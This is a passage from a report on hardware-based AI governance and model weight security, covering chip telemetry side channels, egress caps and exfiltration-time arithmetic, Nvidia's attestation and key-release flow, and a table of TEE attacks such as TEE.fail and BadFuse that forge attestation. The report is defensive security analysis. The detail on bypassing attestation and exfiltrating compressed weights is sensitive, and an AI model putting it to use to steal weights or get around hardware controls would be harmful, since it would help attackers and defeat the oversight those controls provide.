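Regulators can get rougher figures without changing the chips. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Training the BLOOM language model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which a building's electricity meter would easily detect. Classifiers using power, network and memory readings have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and no published study gives an error rate for detecting training from power use alone. For weight security, an electricity meter has the large advantage of needing no connection to the computers.

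A chip could also act on its own readings without reporting them. Under a licensing scheme, the owner would buy permission for a fixed amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop once that amount was used up. O'Gara and colleagues note that enforcing rules on the chip reduces the need to send data to a regulator. But the chip's owner has a strong incentive to defeat the limit, and Nvidia has already had trouble with one such limit.

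### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. The card's software looked for signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, or hash rate. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent people from removing the limiter.

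In March, Nvidia itself released a driver for developers that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May, Nvidia extended a revised limiter to more cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. Mining programs recovered about 70% of full speed by that August and all of it by May 2022, about a year after the revised version appeared. The hackers who stole Nvidia's signing certificates in early 2022 also demanded that the company remove the limiter.

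The episode is evidence about how well usage limits work rather than about weight theft, since nobody lost any data through the limiter. Nvidia had to recognise a forbidden workload on hardware whose owners profited from disguising it, and one careless release undid the first version within weeks. A limit on AI chips would probably have stronger hardware protection than one on consumer graphics cards, but chip smugglers would also have more money at stake than most miners. If regulators lost confidence in such limits, they might ask for more detailed monitoring or compulsory updates, and both would matter more for weight security than the limiter did.

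### What readings reveal about a model

Power draw and temperature are side channels, meaning unintended sources of information about what a device is doing. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied what these two readings reveal about transformers, the type of model behind most current AI systems. Its main experiments used an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU. The attack assumes that the attacker rents one part of a GPU while the victim runs a model on another part. The attacker needs no administrator rights, because ordinary users can read the power and temperature of the whole physical chip.

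The team trained a classifier on recorded readings from known models. In a test with eight public language models and eight public vision models, it identified the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91.25% for vision models. It also identified design settings, such as the number of layers, with 100% accuracy. Accuracy for family identification averaged above 89% when other programs were running on the GPU. The researchers did not recover any weights. They reported the problem to Nvidia, which replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Nvidia also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

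These accuracy figures come from a fairly easy task. The classifier had to recognise designs that resembled its training examples, and the models were much smaller than frontier models, which run across many accelerators and serve many users at once. Frontier laboratories are also unlikely to share a GPU with strangers. The finding matters more for governance because a telemetry service sends the same kind of readings to an outside party, who does not need to share the chip.

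*MoEcho* (2025) examines side channels in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. On an Nvidia A6000, a performance counter showed how much work each expert received, and a second side channel, in the GPU's memory-management hardware, showed the order in which the experts ran. The paper presents this mainly as a threat to users' privacy, because the choice of experts depends on what the user wrote.

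Nvidia's monitoring software provides still finer readings. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists readings for the activity of the compute units, the memory and the separate circuits for different number formats. The readings for those circuits could show what precision a model uses. Even simple memory use gives an upper limit on the size of the weights. If eight accelerators each have 100 gigabytes in use, the weights on them can't take up more than 800 gigabytes.

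Nvidia has treated some leakage between customers as a security flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how one customer on a shared GPU could obtain chip-wide readings influenced by other customers' work. exploitDog's *GHSA-25cp-2qqr-6v8p* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as Low, at 2.5 out of 10. That rating is reasonable for most customers. A laboratory trying to hide the design of an unreleased model may consider the leak more serious, but it would not expose the model's weights.

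### Recovering the weights themselves

Recovering weights through a side channel is much harder, and there are few public results. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights and biases, another kind of trained number, from the electromagnetic emissions of an edge GPU, a small chip for devices outside data centers. *Kraken* (2026) improved on earlier close-range electromagnetic attacks. It also detected emissions from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer card, from farther away. This was a proof of concept that the model leaks information at a distance, and it did not copy the model. The paper describes extracting weights from large language models as largely unexplored.

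*Guess My Weight* (October 2026) reports the recovery of one 32-bit weight from power measurements. The attacker first has to build a profile of how the hardware's power use varies with the numbers it processes. A terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, so an attacker who recovered one per second would need nearly 16,000 years. Attackers could get faster, and *Kraken* points out that they don't always need every weight, but the gap between recovering one weight and stealing a model is very large.

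Ordinary telemetry is also a poor substitute for such measurements. Chaudhuri and colleagues collected about seven readings per second from a chip that can perform tens of trillions of operations per second, so each reading combines trillions of operations. These readings can show the repeating pattern of a model's layers, but they almost certainly hide the value of any single weight. A meter that reported far more often, or counted operations in very small groups, would weaken that protection. Regulators don't need this detail to know whether a training run passed a threshold.

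### Counters in confidential computing mode

In full confidential computing mode, Nvidia switches off the GPU's performance counters. Nvidia explains in its white paper on the Hopper and Blackwell generations that outsiders could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing. This mode also restricts the server's management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. H100 owners can turn confidential computing off, turn it fully on, or choose a developer setting that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. The chip's attestation report shows when the developer setting is in use, so a remote customer can detect it.

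A meter that uses the existing counters therefore can't work in the setting that best protects the weights. If a regulator demanded those readings, a laboratory would have to use the developer setting or turn off confidential computing. The cheapest metering design would then weaken security at the laboratories whose weights are most worth stealing.

Nvidia could avoid this by letting a small piece of trusted firmware read the counters inside the chip and release only a rounded total. That would add a new function on the same chip as the decrypted weights, and someone would have to check it very carefully. CNAS proposes having the TEE prove how much computation a training run used. This adds less to the chip, but the regulator has to trust the TEE to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Electricity meters and chip counts avoid both problems but measure computation less precisely.

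### Flaws in the monitoring software

Telemetry also needs a program to collect it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent requires a monitoring package called Data Center GPU Manager, or DCGM (Nvidia, 2026). The agent only reads data, but the software it depends on can have dangerous bugs.

The most worrying publicly known DCGM flaw dates from August 2021. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Data Center Gpu Manager* rates it 7.8 (High) because any user of a machine could load their own code into the DCGM server program. Nvidia fixed it in version 2.2.9. In March 2023, Nvidia gave a High rating to a second flaw, which could let a user crash the service or tamper with data. The security company Intruder lists a third flaw, rated 6.3 (Medium), that a user could exploit over the network to run a limited amount of code and see a limited amount of data.

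In July 2026 Nvidia patched a flaw in DCGM Exporter, the companion program that passes readings to other monitoring tools. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to 4.8.2 as affected. The flaw scored 8.2 (High) for severity and could lead to denial of service and information disclosure, according to *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker could exploit it without logging in. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) attributes most of the harm to denial of service and rates the loss of confidentiality as low. OpenCVE recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

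AMD's exporter had a similar flaw. AMD rated it 9.2, or Critical, because a remote attacker could change the GPU's configuration and possibly make it unavailable. Operators might reasonably have assumed that nobody could alter a chip through an exporter, since its purpose is to report readings. AMD released fixed versions.

Stolen weights don't appear in any of these records, and most of the flaws would mainly disrupt a service. The number of records is weak evidence of how safe the software is. For example, stack.watch lists no DCGM flaws for 2023, although Nvidia's bulletin list includes one. The 2021 flaw is the most relevant to theft, since an attacker who can run code in a monitoring server gets a foothold on the host.

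### Why a governance channel needs a cap

A cap on outgoing data limits the damage from flaws like these, whatever the attacker does inside the network. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024) that a company might be able to set the cap so low that an attacker who fully controlled its servers still couldn't send the weights out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Text compresses very well, so an AI company can answer its customers under a much lower cap than its uncompressed traffic would need.

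Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report on the new protections described the limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls, many of which followed established practice. Over time, Anthropic expected to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to send the weights out before being detected, even after breaking deeply into its systems. The work had already forced the company to learn how data left its network, which helped it spot intruders. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. *Activating ASL3 protections*, a shorter account, explains that security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic did not design these protections to stop states that specifically targeted it.

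The time a thief needs depends on the size of the weights M, the factor c by which the thief can compress them, and the amount of data R that can leave each day:

T = M / (c × R)

Attackers can compress stolen weights more than defenders once assumed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. This required retraining the damaged copy on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, a step that a company running a model for customers would avoid. A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, scoring 48.5% at a similar level of compression, against about 70% for the original, although they used far less data to repair it. They suggest that larger models may compress even better, perhaps 100-fold or more, but they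 inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test a repaired large model. A cautious defender should still assume that 16-fold compression is possible.

In the earlier example of two terabytes over a capped link, this compression would cut the copying time from 185 days to under 12. Brown and colleagues also assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief stays hidden for all T days of copying with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, that probability is about 16% for the uncompressed copy and 89% for the compressed one.

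Governance reports can be much smaller than customer traffic. Suppose each report is 4 kilobytes and, in the worst case, an attacker fills it entirely with stolen data. The table shows how long the attacker would take to send out one terabyte of weights, depending on how many chips report and how often.

| Reporting schedule | Data out per day | One terabyte | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
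| One chip, once a day | 4 kilobytes | 684,000 years | 43,000 years |
| One chip, every minute | 5.8 megabytes | 475 years | 30 years |
| 10,000 chips, once a day | 40 megabytes | 68 years | 4.3 years |
| 10,000 chips, every minute | 58 gigabytes | 17 days | 1.1 days |

Small reports are safe only if the whole site sends few of them. A per-chip limit is not enough, because frequent reports from a large data center could together carry out a compressed model in about a day. The site needs one cap on all its governance traffic, enforced by a separate device, since an attacker who controls the reporting machine could ignore a limit set there.

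A fixed format reduces the risk further. If a report contains 20 readings, each rounded to three significant figures, each reading can carry about 10 bits. The whole report can then carry about 25 bytes of data an attacker could choose, provided that the device enforcing the cap checks that nothing else in the report can vary. Even with 10,000 chips reporting every minute, sending out the compressed terabyte would take about 174 days. If the site added up its readings and sent one such report a day, it would take millions of years.

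*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends this combination of rate limits, quotas and enforced formats, and also recommends that servers send messages only in response to outside requests. A regulator could follow that rule by requesting each report, but an agent that continuously sends reports unprompted would break it.

The cap does not protect small secrets such as signing keys, or a description of a model's layers, which would fit in one 4-kilobyte report. To protect those, the regulator must ask for fewer and coarser readings, and the laboratory must be able to see what it is sending. Fleet Intelligence's offline mode already allows this in principle, because staff can inspect and round the readings before sending them.

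## Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a regulator verify that a location reply or meter reading came from a genuine chip with unmodified firmware. Without that assurance, the reply or reading is of little use. Weight owners already use the same procedure to decide which machines may decrypt their models, so attestation has a clearer security benefit than the other governance features. But its failure could also spread further, because every chip in a product line depends on one manufacturer's keys and services.

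### From a key in the chip to a verdict

Nvidia has published little about the inner workings of its confidential computing system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on H100 accelerators. Attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret number, the device identity key, into each GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU appears able to read it.

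Nvidia also gives each GPU a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product. The key that made that signature has its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The verifier, the program that checks the GPU, receives a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver on the server. An intruder might have tampered with the driver, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

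Each time the GPU starts, it authenticates and measures its firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the firmware or settings that changes if anyone alters them. The GPU derives an attestation key from its factory secret and certain firmware measurements, so different firmware would produce a different key. It then signs a certificate for the attestation key with the device identity key.

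The verifier first checks every signature in the chain and checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It then sends the GPU a new random number, as a landmark does in a location check. The GPU returns a report containing that number and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its firmware and driver, and fails the GPU if any of them don't match.

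Customers can run the verifier themselves or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed pass-or-fail result. Nvidia labels the second option the most secure in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

Passing attestation shows that the GPU is running firmware that Nvidia has published, but that firmware may still have flaws, and outsiders can't easily look for them because Nvidia keeps most of the code closed. An old version with a known flaw will also pass until Nvidia withdraws that version's reference values or the customer's own rules exclude it. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a revocation check for the certificates that sign these values, so Nvidia can withdraw the values by revoking the certificates.

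Because the GPU depends on a TEE in the server's processor, a full check must cover both. Intel (2026) describes that TEE as a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's verification service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service and combines the results into one verdict for up to eight GPUs. Intel's sample verdict lists each GPU's model, unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is off.

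### Sending weights to a rented server

Suppose an American laboratory wants to run a model on eight GPUs that it rents from a cloud company abroad. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe much the same procedure:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and copies them to the cloud company's storage. It keeps the decryption key on a key server under its own control.
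2. It builds the virtual machine that will run the model and writes a release policy, which lists the software, firmware and GPU settings it will accept.
3. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The laboratory's verifier sends a random number, and the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs. It also includes a temporary public key that it has just created.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values and the release policy.
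5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so only that virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

The cloud company stores the encrypted weights and runs the server, but its administrators should never see the weights unencrypted. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design stops a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, and a thief from finding unencrypted weights on a disk. It doesn't cover side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the program that runs the model, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system. The cloud company can also switch the server off. For a server abroad, physical attack is the most serious of these gaps, because the cloud company, or a government with power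 over it, has physical access to the machine.

A thief who extracted the device identity key from one of those GPUs could sign a report describing a correctly configured GPU when the device at the other end had no protection. The laboratory's verifier would accept the report, the key server would release the decryption key, and the thief could read the weights. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from other processors.

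The laboratory's egress limit would not help, because the laboratory has already sent the terabytes of encrypted weights abroad. The thief needs only the small decryption key. The encrypted copy is a risk even if every attestation report is accurate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could store it for years and decrypt it if the key server fails or someone breaks the encryption.

The software company OPAQUE has the same problem with its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard released in September 2026 for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the key from the chip. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

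Several precautions would limit the damage from a leaked key. Each GPU has its own device identity key, so one leak lets a thief impersonate only one chip. A laboratory could accept only the GPUs it has rented, which would make a key from any other chip useless. Nvidia can also revoke a certificate, and its *API Documentation* says that verifiers can check the status of device certificates in real time. But someone first has to discover the leak, and the certificate won't expire in the meantime. The GPU certificate in Intel's sample verdict is valid until 31 December 9999.

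The key server needs to be secured as carefully as the chip. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the laboratory's cloud administrator account could change the key release policy. A server on the laboratory's premises avoids that risk, but the laboratory has to build it and implement the verification correctly. Under RAND's SL4 and SL5, the key has to stay inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every key release and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

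### Who uses attested hardware

In 2024 OpenAI called for accelerators that could prove their identity cryptographically and keep weights encrypted until they reached the GPU, as The Decoder reported. Nvidia's hardware now does much of this. Gu and colleagues could protect only one GPU at a time on their H100 system, too few for a frontier model. Nvidia has since extended confidential computing to eight linked Blackwell GPUs, and reports that protected models run at up to 98% of normal speed. In the newer Rubin generation, a single protected system can span 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave the protection off, though 98% is the best case.

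*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the post that accompanied Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, describes the work as early research. Not all accelerators supported confidential computing, so Anthropic was building a small trusted program that would run on a separate virtual machine, decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. The program would run only code that several engineers had reviewed and a secure build server had signed. Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers for physical security, and was considering an additional egress limit on the servers that hold decrypted weights.

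Other companies have gone further, though most of the evidence comes from their own product pages. The Canadian AI company Cohere announced an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that nobody who supplies or runs the service, including Cohere, can read a customer's prompts or the model's answers, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel's service as the verifier. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the model, so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't leak data.

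Apple plans to use Nvidia's system to expand Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests for Apple Intelligence. Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights on customers' premises. Nvidia's reference design for this use leaves the model's owner in sole control of the weights even though the customer owns the server. Nvidia also offers a "bare-metal" version, in which a lab runs and verifies the whole machine itself. The cloud company Lambda similarly gives customers direct access to a server's security chip so they can attest the full machine.

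Most of these services protect users' data as well as weights. The blog post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that stealing the weights from such a system would require breaking the same protections that guard users' queries. If so, a company that promises its customers privacy has a commercial reason to maintain its weight security.

Some of the tools are less mature than the announcements suggest. OPAQUE ran its key exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that come with it skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Work by the US standards agency NIST is also still in draft. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) describes a sample system that gives a virtual machine the key to an encrypted AI model only after attestation, and presents it as one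 possible approach.

### What a regulator would add

A regulator would follow the same steps as the laboratory, from the random number to the verdict, but would then accept what the chip reports about its location or use instead of releasing a key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that attested hardware could also let auditors test a model without getting its weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, compares attestation with zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. It notes that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. Attestation is much faster, but the regulator has to trust the chip's maker.

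A leaked device key would let the chip's owner send the regulator false reports. As with location replies, the danger to weights comes from laboratories' key servers accepting reports signed with the same key.

Regular checks would make everyone more dependent on Nvidia's services. A laboratory needs a verdict when a server loads a model, and Fleet Intelligence already runs integrity checks daily. Intel warns that its own service returns no combined verdict if Nvidia's verification service is down. Intel also supports a local verifier, which still needs reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. An outage would stop a laboratory from starting new servers, though servers that already had their keys could keep running. If chips had to pass a new check to keep working, as they might under the licences CNAS sketched, a long outage could halt every chip covered by the rule.

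Isolated sites could use Trust Outpost, Nvidia's software for keeping local copies of the reference and revocation data. But a site that updated its copies once a month might accept a revoked certificate for weeks, depending on how long a cached answer stays valid. In its September 2026 terms for confidential computing, Nvidia (2026) requires companies that cache its data for their own customers to publish how often they cache it and to warn that Nvidia may update more often.

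Each check also leaves a record. The privacy notice for Nvidia's verification service says Nvidia collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. Nvidia could learn from frequent checks when a cluster starts up and roughly where it is. A regulator that received the same data would have much of the chip registry discussed earlier, without having to ask owners for it. The terms also list a "device unique identity key pair" among the data Nvidia may collect. Taken literally, that would include the private key, which Gu and colleagues found should never leave the chip. The wording is probably just careless, but Nvidia should clarify it, since a store of those keys would be an extremely valuable target for attackers.

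The damage from a breach depends on which part fails, as the table sets out.

| What an attacker controls | What could go wrong | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's device identity key | Another device passes as that GPU | Revocation, once someone notices; key servers that accept only listed GPUs |
| The key that signs the service's verdicts | False passes for any GPU, accepted by everyone who relies on the service | A new signing key; laboratories that check the evidence themselves |
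| The key that signs reference values | Verifiers accept firmware they should reject | Revocation of the signing certificate |
| Nvidia's key for certifying GPUs | Certificates for GPUs that Nvidia never made | New certificates for every GPU that the key covered |

### One investment or one point of failure

Governance and weight security need many of the same improvements, such as tamper-resistant chips and encrypted links between them. O'Gara and colleagues want the hardware to resist well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Anthropic has asked chip designers who don't yet offer confidential computing to build it in. The worked case strengthens this argument, because a laboratory that rents a server abroad, like a regulator, has to trust a report from a chip that somebody else physically controls. If export enforcement pushed chipmakers to make chips that resist physical attacks,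 laboratories would benefit too.

The argument is weaker for keys and services. Better tamper resistance makes every chip safer, but each new organisation that relies on the same verification service gives attackers another reason to break into it. A government that depended on the service would probably want some influence over it, and might bring in a contractor with administrator access. Nvidia's threat model doesn't cover a compromised attestation administrator, so each additional administrator adds a risk that the hardware can't remove.

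Still, laboratories that use Nvidia's confidential computing already depend on its certificates, so governance would not create this point of failure. The weights of a frontier model alone could justify a top-priority state operation against those certificates. Governance would change how many people have access to the service and how many chips a failure affects. Laboratories can avoid much of the added risk by checking evidence themselves and keeping their key servers separate from any regulator's system. A separate key for governance reports would also help.

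Anthropic has considered letting other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. A laboratory could extend the idea to weights by requiring two organisations to approve the release of a key, so that an intruder in one verification service couldn't unlock the weights. But both organisations would still be checking signatures that lead back to the same Nvidia chip, so an attacker with a stolen device key would deceive both.

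## How trusted execution environments have been broken

Remote attestation is reliable only if attackers can't obtain the secrets used to sign its reports. Researchers have extracted such secrets from Intel and AMD processors several times since 2018. Intel's SGX protects a small part of a program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. An Nvidia GPU in confidential computing mode needs either TDX or SEV-SNP on its host server.

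### Attacks from 2018 to 2026

Two research teams published Foreshadow in August 2018, after warning Intel in January. The attack used only software running on the machine to read data protected by SGX, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel issued new microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, and changed the hardware in later chips. In 2020, SGAxe extracted SGX attestation keys from machines that had Intel's earlier fixes installed, and Intel responded with more microcode and new keys.

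Old flaws can be exploited again through new attacks. In 2025 researchers used L1TF Reloaded, which builds on Foreshadow, to read memory on a cloud server that Google had set aside for them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google paid them $151,515 and fixed the affected systems, while Amazon said the flaw did not affect customers' data on its Nitro system.

AMD's protection has also been broken. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted neural network weights from a TEE. HyperTheft comes closest to the theft that AI laboratories fear, but the networks ran on an ordinary processor, not an accelerator. BadRAM (December 2024) used about $10 of equipment to make a tampered SEV-SNP machine pass attestation. AMD released firmware to stop it.

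Three physical attacks followed in the autumn of 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, the current generation.

Most of the 2026 attacks targeted AMD. *StackWarp* (2026), a release from the German security research center CISPA, describes a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that lets a cloud operator interfere with protected virtual machines. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gave a malicious host full access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, it worked every time. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presented BadFuse, which used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, which let a malicious host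 read and change data inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation. DDRop, a hardware attack on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, followed in September, as reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The table covers eleven of these attacks. "Administrator" means control of the host server's system software, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

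| Attack | Product | Access needed | Equipment cost | What it exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Software only | None | Protected data, attestation keys | Microcode, then a hardware fix in later chips |
| SGAxe (2020) | Intel SGX | Software only | None | Attestation keys | Microcode and new keys |
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator and brief physical access | About $10 | False attestation reports | Firmware update |
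| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 servers | Administrator and physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys | Out of scope, no fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 servers | Physical | About $50 | Protected data; attestation keys on Intel | Out of scope, no fix |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | Administrator and physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; other keys on AMD; reliance on Nvidia GPU reports | Out of scope, no fix |
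| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator, software only | None | Integrity of protected machines | Rated low; server patches since July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator, software only | None | Protected data, false attestation reports | — |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Software only | None | Secret behind attestation keys | First step patched |
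| Staleus (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator, software only | None | Protected data in an attested machine | — |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | — | Memory protection | — |

### Keys, fixes and new hardware

Six of the eleven attacks exposed an attestation key or the secret behind it. Two more, BadRAM and Fabricked, produced false attestation reports without taking a key. In those eight cases, a remote customer could have received a convincing report from a machine whose protection no longer worked. The proportion is probably lower among all TEE flaws, because researchers name and publicize the most serious ones.

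The software attacks usually had software fixes, but the fixes took months. Foreshadow became public about seven months after the first warning to Intel. SecurityWeek reported that AMD had offered patches for StackWarp on its server processors since July 2025, six months before CISPA's announcement. For two other flaws, Mior and Skyfall, AMD listed fixes dated 12 August 2026 but did not plan to supply the firmware that server makers need until November and December. Server makers then have to turn that firmware into updates, and customers have to install them.

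AMD rated StackWarp as low severity even though it affects the protection customers buy a TEE for. Severity scores are generally lower when an attack requires administrator rights. That makes sense for most software, but a TEE is meant to keep the administrator out, so customers shouldn't rely on the score alone.

Fixing the code does not always restore trust in a chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that each processor derives its attestation keys from secrets that AMD fuses into the silicon. Anyone who extracts the secret from a Milan processor can forge its attestation reports for any firmware version, including the latest. AMD patched the first step of that attack, but a patch can't replace a fused secret that somebody has already copied. Customers would have to identify the compromised chip and stop accepting it. The damage is limited to one chip because every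 processor has its own secret.

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail have no software fix. Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so protection requires new processors. A data center that bought affected servers in 2025 may keep them for years. Past attacks suggest that vendors can usually patch a software flaw within a year, but a physical weakness in memory encryption tends to last as long as the hardware.

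The price of a physical attack has also fallen. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) cites earlier work that put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Its own setup cost under $1,000, which would be within an amateur's budget on RAND's scale. That figure excludes the server and the researchers' expertise, so it doesn't show that an amateur could carry out the attack. But once experts have published an attack, others need less skill to repeat it, and the price of the setup is no longer much of an obstacle.

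### What TEE.fail exposed

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack on 28 October 2025. According to CyberInsider, they notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) gives the time needed as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes.

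On Intel processors, the attack exposed the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The researchers extracted it from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. A computer with no Intel processor can use the stolen key to pass as one with Intel's protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

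AMD's processors resisted these attacks somewhat better than Intel's. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a defence AMD added to its latest generation. They do not report taking AMD's own attestation keys, although Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists both Intel's and AMD's attestation keys among the results. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the difference to Intel's SGX and TDX keeping the attestation key in main memory, where physical attacks like these can reach it.

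A false TDX report also undermines the protection around an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's own attestation report doesn't prove that the GPU belongs to the virtual machine that presents the report, so the researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs that offer this protection.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on two applications built with dstack, a tool for running software in TDX with Nvidia's protection. One hosted programmers' notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation even though their work ran without any TEE. A user of the chat service would have believed that hardware was protecting the conversation, although the server's owner could read all of it. The team attacked copies of the services, not the real networks.

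A laboratory that sends weights to a rented server depends on the same two reports. If neither report can show which machine is answering, the laboratory's key server could release the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers didn't try this with a laboratory's weights, but their chat test is close to it, since a service that runs a model outside a TEE also holds the model's weights outside it.

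TEE.fail found a weakness in how a customer of Nvidia's system checks that the processor and the GPU belong together. It did not extract a GPU key or read a GPU's memory. A chipmaker can change this check more easily than it can change memory encryption, but even a perfect link between the processor and the GPU would leave the customer trusting a processor whose reports an attacker could forge.

### Nvidia's promise and its reply

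*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) set three goals for Nvidia's system. One was to prevent interposers, devices that read data passing along a connection, from leaking data or code from the GPU's link to the server or from the server's memory. Nvidia kept that goal in the white paper it updated in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail. The white paper counts interposers as "basic" physical attacks, which the system should resist, and leaves only "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope.

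TEE.fail used an interposer on the server's memory. Intel and AMD, not Nvidia, provide the encryption that protects that memory, and both exclude this kind of attack from their security guarantees. Nvidia's security goals therefore included a protection that its suppliers did not offer. TEE.fail did not break Nvidia's own encryption of the connection between processor and GPU.

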